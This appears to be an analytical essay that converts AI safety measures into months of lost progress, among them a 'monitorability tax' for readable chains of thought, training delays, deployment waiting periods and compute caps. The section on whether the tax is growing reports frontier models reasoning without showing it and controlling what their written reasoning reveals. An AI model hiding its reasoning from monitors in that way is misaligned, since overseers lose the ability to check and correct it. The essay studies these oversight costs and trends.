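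To isolate the effect of size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned a factor of 100, then used reinforcement learning to train each one on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran every model at a range of reasoning efforts and compared them at the same average pass rate on GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and Codeforces (programming contests).

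A developer that would otherwise run a large model at low effort could generally run a smaller one at higher effort instead. It would get about the same capability, and the reasoning would be easier to monitor. The price is extra inference compute. Computation per answer is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the inference multiplier M is

M = (parameters × tokens for the smaller model) / (parameters × tokens for the larger model)

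As a made-up example, suppose the large model writes 1,000 tokens, and a model a tenth of its size needs 20,000 tokens to do as well. Then M = 0.1 × 20 = 2. The value of M depends on which two models a developer compares and how much each one writes.

OpenAI also uses "monitorability tax" to mean a loss of capability. The developer could have spent the extra compute on letting the large model reason for longer, which would have raised its score. The smaller model is slightly less capable than that, according to OpenAI, but much easier to monitor. The multiplier and the lost score measure the same penalty, so converting both to months and adding them would count it twice.

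The evidence comes from one training run per model. The medium-sized model was clearly off the trend, which could be chance, and a second run might have changed any of the other models' results. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so a small model might fall further behind on unfamiliar work than it does in mathematics.

The result concerns large models at low effort, but a frontier developer that wants a record score will run its largest model at high effort. A smaller model may be unable to match that however long it reasons, in which case switching to it would lose some capability.

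### Why the training formula fails

At the ends of OpenAI's range, the smaller model needs a hundredth of the larger model's pretraining compute. Putting a penalty factor of 1/100 into the formula for training compute, with 15-fold yearly growth, would give a penalty of minus 20 months. By that calculation, a developer would get 20 months ahead by choosing the model that needs more compute to run.

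The formula includes the one-time cost of training but leaves out the added cost of reasoning longer for every answer. Suppose the smaller model saves $1 billion in training but adds one cent to the cost of each answer. A service that answers a billion questions a day would use up the saving in 100 days. A developer that trains the large model anyway, for other customers, saves nothing on training.

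### Converting the extra cost

One way to express the recurring cost in months is to ask how long prices take to fall by the same factor:

months = 12 × ln M / ln R

R is the factor by which the price of a fixed capability falls each year. Falling prices offset a doubling of inference cost in 3.6 months if R is 10 and in 7.6 months if R is 3.

| Inference multiplier M | Months at R = 3 | Months at R = 5 | Months at R = 10 |
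|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 17.6 | 12.0 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 17.2 | 12.0 |

The developer can sell the more readable model today at the same capability, but at a higher price. These months are how long it will take for that model to cost what the less readable one costs now. They don't mean the developer's model is less capable than its rivals' models.

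A developer can lower M by using the extra computation only when somebody wants to examine an answer closely. OpenAI found in preliminary tests that asking a model a follow-up question about its answer produced more useful reasoning to read. If follow-up questions doubled the computation for one answer in 20, M would average 1.05, equivalent to 8 days of price decline at the 10-fold rate and 16 days at the 3-fold rate.

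### How fast prices fall

The best estimates of R come from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). They calculated the price of running each model on a whole benchmark by combining archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens the model used. They then estimated how quickly that price fell at a given score, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

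| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price (90% interval) | Months to recover doubled inference |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 5.0 (3.4 to 9.3) |
| AIME | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 3.4 (2.6 to 5.0) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32) | 5.4 (2.4 to never) |

The interval for SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, rests on 13 data points and includes rising prices, so it barely constrains R. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* also reports that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year.

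Some older figures are much higher. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes drops of more than 10-fold in the price per token at equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025, and Gundlach and colleagues cite a range of 10- to 1,000-fold a year from the same research. But price per token is the wrong measure here, because newer models often cost less per token but write many more tokens, and the monitorability tax consists of extra tokens.

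R also depends heavily on capability. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for models with the highest GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for those with the lowest. At those rates, falling prices would offset a doubling of inference in 2.4 months for the highest-scoring models and in nearly 16 months for the lowest-scoring ones.

### Algorithms, hardware and competition

Prices can fall because sellers accept thinner margins, even if answers cost the same to produce. To separate out this effect, Gundlach and colleagues look at open-weight models. Anyone can run these, so sellers can't charge much more than the cost of the chips. Prices for these models fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME.

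Next, they remove the effect of cheaper hardware, assuming the cost of computation falls 30 percent a year, a factor of 1.43. That leaves a yearly factor of 3.2 on GPQA Diamond and 3.3 on AIME, which they attribute to algorithms, broadly defined to include better data and distillation. Using Epoch AI's newer hardware figure of 1.49 lowers both to about 3.1.

Multiplying the parts gives back the total:

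GPQA Diamond: 3.2 × 1.43 × 1.16 = 5.3

AIME: 3.3 × 1.43 × 2.5 = 11.7

The last factor in each line is the part attributed to competition. It accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two benchmarks. As the ratio of two uncertain rates, it is also the least certain of the three factors, and competition can't cut margins forever.

The right value of R depends on who is paying:

| Who pays for doubled inference | What lowers the cost | R | Months |
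|---|---|---|---|
| A customer, on AIME | algorithms, hardware and competition | 11.7 | 3.4 |
| A customer, on GPQA Diamond | algorithms, hardware and competition | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| A developer that keeps buying new chips | algorithms and hardware | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| A developer with a fixed set of chips | algorithms | 3 | 7.6 |

A developer short of chips may care more about how many answers it can serve than about what each one costs. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold. If a developer's capacity grew as fast as the world's, doubling the computation per answer would offset five and a half months of growth.

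Past price declines may be a poor guide to future ones. Epoch AI suspects that models below some size can't be good general agents however developers distil them. It also notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured price decline may overstate how quickly useful work gets cheaper.

None of these rates accounts for readability either. If developers make answers cheaper by training models to write less, the price of a readable answer falls more slowly than R, and the waits in the tables are too short.

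By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of using the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. At those rates, a developer that doubles its inference cost is charging what the best model would cost three to eight months later anyway. Customers who already pay for record performance may hardly notice the increase, unlike customers with a fixed budget.

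### Converting the lost score

The second conversion uses the score lost when inference spending is held equal. Like the earlier conversion for benchmark drops, it divides the change in log-odds by the yearly gain. For a customer on a fixed budget, the relevant figure is the yearly gain at a constant price, which Gundlach and colleagues estimated separately.

OpenAI's average pass rate mixes three benchmarks, so it can't go into this formula. Suppose instead that a smaller model scores 78 percent on one benchmark and a larger model with the same inference budget scores 80. Their log-odds differ by 0.12.

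| Benchmark | Yearly gain at a fixed price | Months lost | Yearly gain of the best models at any price | Months lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.68 | 2.1 | 1.00 | 1.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.89 | 1.6 | 1.00 | 1.4 |
| AIME | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

The last column is the lag behind the frontier. It uses only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, so the paces are rough.

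The same study can be used to check the conversion by cost. On GPQA Diamond, a tenfold higher price goes with a gain of 0.57 in log-odds, so a doubled price goes with about 0.17. This assumes that the published price coefficient refers to a tenfold change, the only reading that fits the study's other results. At a gain of 0.68 in log-odds a year, doubling the price equals 3.0 months of progress, compared with 5.0 months from the price trend. Both estimates use the same data, but one comes from predicting the score and the other from predicting the price, and scatter in the data makes their results differ. The true figure probably lies between them.

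### Waiting for the answer

OpenAI left response time out of its comparison, but for some products it matters more than cost. In the earlier example, the large model writes 1,000 tokens and the small one writes 20,000. If the large model writes 50 tokens a second, its user waits 20 seconds. If the small model writes four times as fast, its user still waits 100 seconds, which is five times as long for twice the computation.

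Falling prices may not shorten that wait. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a company can't split one chain of thought among many chips the way it can split up customers. Companies often cut prices by serving many users at once on the same chips, which makes each user wait longer. The estimates of R also contain little information about speed, because Gundlach and colleagues chose the cheapest seller of each model, and cheap sellers are often slow.

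Faster chips shorten the wait, but slowly. If writing speed improved 1.41-fold a year, as the speed of chips in frontier training runs has, it would take two years to offset a doubled wait and nearly five to offset a fivefold one. This is a rough guide, since writing speed usually depends more on how fast a chip reads the model's weights from memory than on how fast it calculates.

Better algorithms could shorten the wait sooner by getting the same result from fewer tokens. But if the model skips steps that a monitor needs to read, the developer loses the benefit of readable reasoning.

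How much a slow answer matters depends on the job. An extra hour makes little difference to a report that runs overnight, but a 100-second pause makes a voice assistant useless. An agent falls in between because it spends part of its time waiting for other programs. If a one-hour task consists of 30 minutes of writing and 30 minutes of running tests, writing for five times as long makes the task take three hours.

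The slowdown matters more to a developer that uses the model for its own research. Running more copies at once maintains total output, but researchers still wait longer for each result before they can choose the next experiment. Reinforcement learning also slows down, because the model has to write out many attempts during training. The monitorability tax could then become a growth penalty, even if customers never notice it.

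### Whether the tax is growing

The tax grows if large models get better at reasoning without writing it out. A developer then has to pick a smaller model, or make it write more, to see the same amount of reasoning.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) found that this ability improves when the pretrained model is better at predicting text, and also with some architectural changes. The study also examined a second warning sign, how far a model can control what its written reasoning shows. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase that control. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

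This conclusion is more pessimistic than OpenAI's in December 2025, when it examined two large reinforcement-learning runs and saw no meaningful loss of monitorability. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had warned that more reinforcement learning could make written reasoning less legible. The two OpenAI studies measured different things, so the later one doesn't overturn the earlier result.

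Two other reports from late 2026 also give reason to expect a higher M, though neither measures it. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers thought OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text than earlier models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable were weakening in the institute's pre-release tests.

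In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning before answering. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes. That length has doubled roughly every year since 2019, with a 95 percent interval of 167 to 691 days for the doubling time. When question length is measured by the number of tokens another reasoning model needs, the doubling time is 437 days.

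Nobody has shown that M grows as fast as that token measure, but if it did, it would rise about 1.8-fold a year. The wait for prices to catch up would lengthen by 3.0 months every year at R = 10, or by 6.3 months at R = 3. At R = 10, readable answers would still get cheaper, by 5.6-fold a year instead of 10-fold, but they would fall further behind the alternative each year.

The tax may also not grow for long tasks. METR's time horizons, measured with written reasoning allowed, double every 3.6 months and have reached 27 hours. The two sets of tasks differ, but the gap between three minutes and 27 hours is large enough that models probably still have to write down most of the reasoning for a day's work. If so, the tax would grow fastest for short questions, where the reasoning is brief and the extra tokens take little compute in absolute terms.

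A change of architecture could break both trends. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes each token through some of its layers repeatedly and so does more calculation before it writes. A developer that rejected this design would mainly need more training compute, and the ordinary formula would apply again. If the design halved the compute needed for a given capability, giving it up would set the developer back 3.1 months.

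Additional training could also shrink the tax. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that an added stage of training substantially restored monitorability in models whose written reasoning had become less informative. The researchers created these models for the experiment, so the result may not carry over to a frontier model. If it does, developers could replace some of the extra compute used for each answer with a one-time increase in training compute.

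## Training delays, waiting periods and slower compute growth

A developer can also choose safety by delaying work on a model without changing its design. The penalty is then already in weeks or months, but it still needs converting, because a six-week delay can set the developer back by anything from a few days to the full six weeks. The setback depends on what the developer does in the meantime and which date matters.

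The two measures that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 are both delays. It put back the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into better ones. Dario Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", but the AI Futures Project's median forecast was that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. Both can be right, because Amodei was comparing Anthropic with its rivals, while the forecasters were estimating when AI will reach a particular level.

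### Six weeks against the competition

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable but wants companies to slow down enough to manage the risks. Anthropic meant to use a six-week training delay to guard the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary.

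In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei justifies the phrase "very substantial" by arguing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is nearly half the gap between American companies. It is 12 to 23 percent of the lead over Chinese models.

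With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, a six-week delay is equivalent to a penalty factor of 15^(42/365) = 1.37, so a training method that needed 37 percent more compute would put Anthropic equally far behind. On the ECI trend, the delay corresponds to a loss of about 1.6 points, which could decide whether Anthropic or OpenAI leads the index but is too small to confirm from the scores.

A pause sets a lab back less relative to a rival that also paused. Kahn (2026) noted in August that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks that year after a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's pauses each delayed a model by their full length, Anthropic lost only four weeks relative to OpenAI.

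Six weeks is also the most that the delayed model will trail the frontier trend when it comes out, and it would trail by that much only if the company carried out its November plans unchanged in January. A run that starts in January can use what researchers learned in November and December. If methods improve 3-fold a year, six weeks of improvement is equivalent to 1.14 times as much compute, or 17 days of frontier progress, so the model would be 25 days behind the trend instead of 42. If Anthropic also adds chips at the usual rate, the model could be level with the trend, and the penalty would be that customers had to use the previous model for six weeks longer.

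A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and needed the six weeks for later-stage training anyway. If so, the company lost less than six weeks of progress. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers to safety work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved off pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. If they don't return in January, their absence could slow Anthropic for longer than six weeks.

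### Why the forecast is only two or three days

The estimate of 2 to 3 days comes from the AI Futures Model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the model as a way to predict when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding or superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In the model, people and AI systems design and run experiments that lead to better algorithms. Better algorithms and growing computing power produce better AI systems, which speed up the next round of experiments. ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the model in *AI Takeoff*. In this variant, compute follows a fixed projection of about 2.8-fold growth a year, however fast AI improves. AI's research taste, meaning its judgement about which experiments to run and how to interpret them, rises by three standard deviations for each year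 of progress at the 2025 pace.

A pretraining delay interrupts only one part of this loop. Researchers keep running experiments using the models they already have, and the company's stock of chips keeps growing. The main loss comes some months later, when researchers have to work with an older model for six extra weeks. Losing 2 to 3 days of progress over those six weeks is equivalent to running all research at about 94 percent of its normal pace.

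A separate calculation suggests that the loss should be well below six weeks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) infers from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI help makes progress there 1.7 times as fast. If Anthropic gave up all AI help for six weeks, it would lose 42 × (1 − 1/1.7) = 17 days. It will lose less than that because it will still have the help of an older model. The difference between the older and newer models could be larger by the time the delayed model would have been ready, which is a reason to agree with Lifland that 2 to 3 days is slightly too low.

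The six weeks matter most to someone deciding which company's model to buy next spring. A government that wants to know how long it has to prepare for dangerous AI should use the shorter estimate, and even that may be too long. If OpenAI reaches the dangerous level first, a delay at Anthropic changes the date only to the extent that OpenAI would have learned from Anthropic's model.

### Waits that add up

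The 14-day wait is shorter than the pretraining delay, but it has a larger effect in the same model because it applies to every new frontier model. Amodei also proposed that the law require all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days at first and let an agency extend the period. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted only the 14-day wait.

Lifland estimates the effect on two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates AI research. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock use the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

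| Wait after each new model | Milestone | Delay to the milestone | Days of delay per day of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | SAR | about 2 weeks | 1.0 |
| 14 days | TED-AI | about 4 weeks | 2.0 |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | 2.6 |
| 60 to 90 days | SAR | about 2 months | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| 60 to 90 days | TED-AI | about 3.5 to 5 months | 1.7 to 1.8 |
| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | 2.1 |

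Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Anthropic will no longer be able to stop its AI after six more generations of models. If research stopped completely during a 14-day wait for each generation, the total delay would be 84 days, which Häggström considers hopelessly inadequate. Gould and Bostock's figure is 37 days, less than half of that, because research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

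A rough formula covers both cases:

delay = n × w × (1 − v_old / v_new)

Here n is the number of new models, w is the length of each wait, and v_old and v_new are the speeds of research with the old model and the new one. Häggström's sum is the case in which v_old is zero. If each new model doubles the speed of research, 14 days with the old model produce as much as 7 days with the new one, so the company loses 7 days per wait. Over six models it loses 42 days, close to the 37 in the simulation. If each new model speeds up research by only 10 percent, the company loses 8 days over six waits. The formula is less accurate for long waits. With doubling, it gives a loss of 180 days for six 60-day waits, compared with 126 in the simulation.

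Later milestones are delayed more because the company has gone through more waits by then. The company also loses more progress with each successive wait if the newest models speed up research by an increasing factor.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested a much longer lag, with companies allowed to use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. At 14 ECI points a year, they would be doing AI research with models 10.5 points below their best. One advantage the proposal lists is that a lag has a larger effect when AI is improving itself quickly. People who doubt that AI will do so should expect the rule to have little effect, which gives them less reason to oppose it.

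The length of the delay also depends on what counts as a new model. Lifland assumed, generously, that the 60- to 90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement. A company that waits only after major releases, and uses improved versions of older models immediately, loses less time.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a stricter procedure. The developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of a model's exact weights and could use that version only for safety testing until 10 days had passed, or perhaps 90 under later rules. It could keep training the model in the meantime. annawang chose not to block training because better algorithms would pile up while it was on hold. The developer could then use them all in its next run, which is one reason that delays to training shrink.

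### How reliable the forecasts are

The model behind all of these estimates had recently underestimated the chance of an important development. Less than three months before METR's assessment, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's finding. They now expect a SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

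METR's finding is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when METR includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74, which matches the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use.

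If Anthropic used no AI at all during a 14-day wait today, the same calculation shows it would lose about 1 day of progress at METR's low figure, 6 days at the central one and 8 at the high one. The real loss is smaller because the company keeps its older models. So a total delay of several weeks depends mostly on how much future models will speed up research, which nobody has measured.

The dates of the milestones are even less certain. ronbodkin split research taste into two skills: choosing small experiments whose results will hold up in large training runs, and judging whether a better test score reflects anything valuable. The second is harder to learn because the answer is harder to check. When both skills improve at the rate in the AI Futures Model, ronbodkin's version of the model reaches TED-AI in June 2027. When the second skill improves by half a standard deviation, rather than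 three, per year of progress, the date moves to February 2029.

That one assumption moves the date by 20 months, four times the longest delay in the table. The estimated delays are somewhat more trustworthy than the dates, because comparing two runs with the same inputs cancels some of the errors. But an error in the estimate of how much AI speeds up research doesn't cancel, because the delay depends on that speedup.

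### How slower compute growth delays progress

Waiting periods restrict which models a company can use for research. A shortage of chips, or a legal limit on compute, also restricts how many experiments it can run. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what this would do to METR's time horizon. They start from the assumption that the horizon depends on effective compute:

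Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the quality of the algorithms. F can be almost any smooth function. If g stands for a quantity's growth rate (the yearly change in its logarithm), then

g(Y) = γ × (g(C) + g(A))

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent.

The next step is to explain where better algorithms come from. Whitfill and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation, with E for the compute spent on experiments:

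g(A) ∝ E^λ / A^β

More experiments speed up algorithmic progress, and λ sets by how much. Progress also gets harder as the algorithms improve, because researchers find the easy ideas first, and β sets how quickly. If E grows steadily, g(A) settles at the rate where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast:

λ × g(E) = β × g(A), so g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

Finally, suppose training and experiments each keep a fixed share of total research compute, R. Then C, E and R all grow at the same rate, and

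g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(R)

Compute and the horizon have both grown steadily in the past, which implies that γ is constant. The horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of compute. If compute's growth rate halves, a horizon that doubled every 3.6 months will double every 7.2 months.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation that remained after they allowed for differences between families and benchmarks. The figure rose to 95 percent when they corrected for how well each model's size suited its amount of training text. The slope was a little flatter for the largest models, and they don't consider the test decisive.

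They then applied the relation to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, it arrives seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If horizons double every 7 months before 2028 and every 14 months afterwards, a milestone that is two doublings away when the slowdown begins arrives 14 months late, while one that is six doublings away arrives 42 months late.

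Those dates now look far too late. METR measured a horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings longer. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, models would reach a one-month horizon in about September 2027, before the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues expected.

Recent progress also casts doubt on the relation itself. Horizons have been growing about twice as fast as the 7-month trend in the paper, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic. Whitfill and colleagues left out research labour and warned that their model would fail if AI researchers could speed up progress without more compute. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that such a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one. However,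 Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report arguing that millions of automated researchers could still be limited by how well they can divide and recombine their work.

An appendix by Whitfill and colleagues adds labour to the equation, which reduces the effect of slower compute growth. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally for finding better algorithms, both have been growing as fast as training compute, and g(A)/g(C) is the ratio implied by 3-fold algorithmic progress and 5-fold compute growth. If compute growth then halves while labour keeps growing as before, the horizon grows at 60 percent of its old rate instead of 50 percent. If AI makes research labour grow faster than before, the horizon's growth slows even less.

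A slowdown that affects every developer also increases the number of months a given capability penalty represents. If the growth of training compute halves and algorithms keep improving 3-fold a year, a doubled compute requirement sets a developer back 4.4 months instead of 3.1. If algorithmic progress halves as well, the lag is 6.1 months.

Compute growth may slow even without a new law. According to Epoch AI, companies have to order and build further ahead as their stock of compute grows, and in one projection each tenfold increase adds a year of lead time. Training runs could keep growing 5-fold a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of their chips, but that would leave less compute for experiments and slow the search for better algorithms.

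### A cap on research compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a legal or voluntary limit on the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. It roughly estimates that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

The equations of Whitfill and colleagues give a similar answer. Larsen and Dean illustrate their proposal with a company that spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research. A 15 percent cap would cut that by a factor of 4.3. Less compute for experiments also means worse algorithms, so in the long run the company falls behind by the time it takes total research compute to grow 4.3-fold. That is 10.8 months if compute grows 5-fold a year, or 17 months at the 2.8-fold growth in the AI Futures Model. The standard formula for a training penalty gives only 6.4 months because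 it assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate as before.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect a compute cap to slow progress immediately and a deployment lag to matter more later, when the newest models do most of the research. They would ideally combine the two.

The same safety budget can delay later models by months or not at all, depending on where its compute comes from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Moving chips to safety research from capabilities research delays later models, while moving them from customers leaves the dates unchanged but reduces the service customers receive.

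### When a safety choice slows research

The growth penalty in the earlier example cuts a developer's pace from 14 ECI points a year to 12.6. After two years, the developer is 2.8 points behind, or 12 × 2.8 / 14 = 2.4 months of progress at the original pace. The lag grows by 1.2 months each year and exceeds a one-off delay of six weeks after about 14 months.

A developer could slow its research like this without changing the final training run. It might run every experiment in a closely monitored environment, which takes extra compute. It might also let only weaker, more trusted models work on its research. Estimating the effect requires knowing how much experiments and labour each contribute to progress.

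Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the opposite direction, estimating how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. If training compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase roughly 4- to 9-fold. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's guess to about 10-fold. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up.

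Because of the square root, losing labour or experiments also slows algorithmic progress less than proportionally. If a developer's research models do 10 percent less work, the developer finds better algorithms only about 5 percent more slowly. Total progress slows by even less, because training compute keeps growing.

The table shows the lag after the first year for three safety choices. Algorithms account for 41 percent of total progress when algorithmic progress is 3-fold and compute growth is 5-fold. Their share is 70 percent if faster algorithmic progress has doubled the total pace.

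| Safety choice | Slowdown in algorithmic progress | Lag if algorithms are 41% of progress | Lag if algorithms are 70% of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every experiment needs 10% more compute | 4.7% | 7 days | 12 days |
| Research models do 10% less work | 5.1% | 8 days | 13 days |
| Research models do half as much work | 29% | 43 days | 75 days |

Experiments would have to become 36 to 76 percent more expensive to lower the developer's pace from 14 to 12.6 points a year. Moderate monitoring probably adds much less than that to their cost. Banning the newest models from research could easily slow the developer more than such an increase would, if Cotra is right that they multiply researchers' output tenfold and the older models are much less useful.

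However, a one-off rise in the compute each experiment needs may not slow a developer's rate of progress in the long run. In the equation that Whitfill and colleagues use, a developer that runs fewer experiments progresses more slowly at first, but its growth rate recovers because it has more easy ideas left to find. They expect most of this adjustment to take months. If every experiment permanently needs 10 percent more compute, the developer's lag settles at about 9 days. If its training runs also need 10 percent more compute, the lag settles at 22 days.

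The lag keeps widening only if the cost of safety measures keeps rising. If these measures made both experiments and training another 10 percent more expensive each year, the developer would fall another 22 days behind each year. This could happen if more capable models need more elaborate monitoring.

AI-assisted research can prevent the recovery. A developer that restricts its research models falls behind, and its next models are then less useful for research than its rivals' models. Suppose the frontier gains 14 points in the first year and 28 in the second. If a developer always moves at 90 percent of the frontier's pace, it is 4.2 points behind after two years, or 1.8 months at the second-year rate. If its pace instead depends on its own models, and it is 10 percent slower than the frontier was at the same level, after 24 months it reaches the level the frontier reached after 21.6, which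 leaves it 5.6 points, or 2.4 months, behind.

These calculations leave out what companies learn from one another's papers, products and former employees. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about 4 to 8 months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms. An American developer that slows down can also copy some of what its faster rivals discover, so it should fall behind more slowly than calculated. This effect is smaller if all the leading companies slow down together, because each has less to copy.
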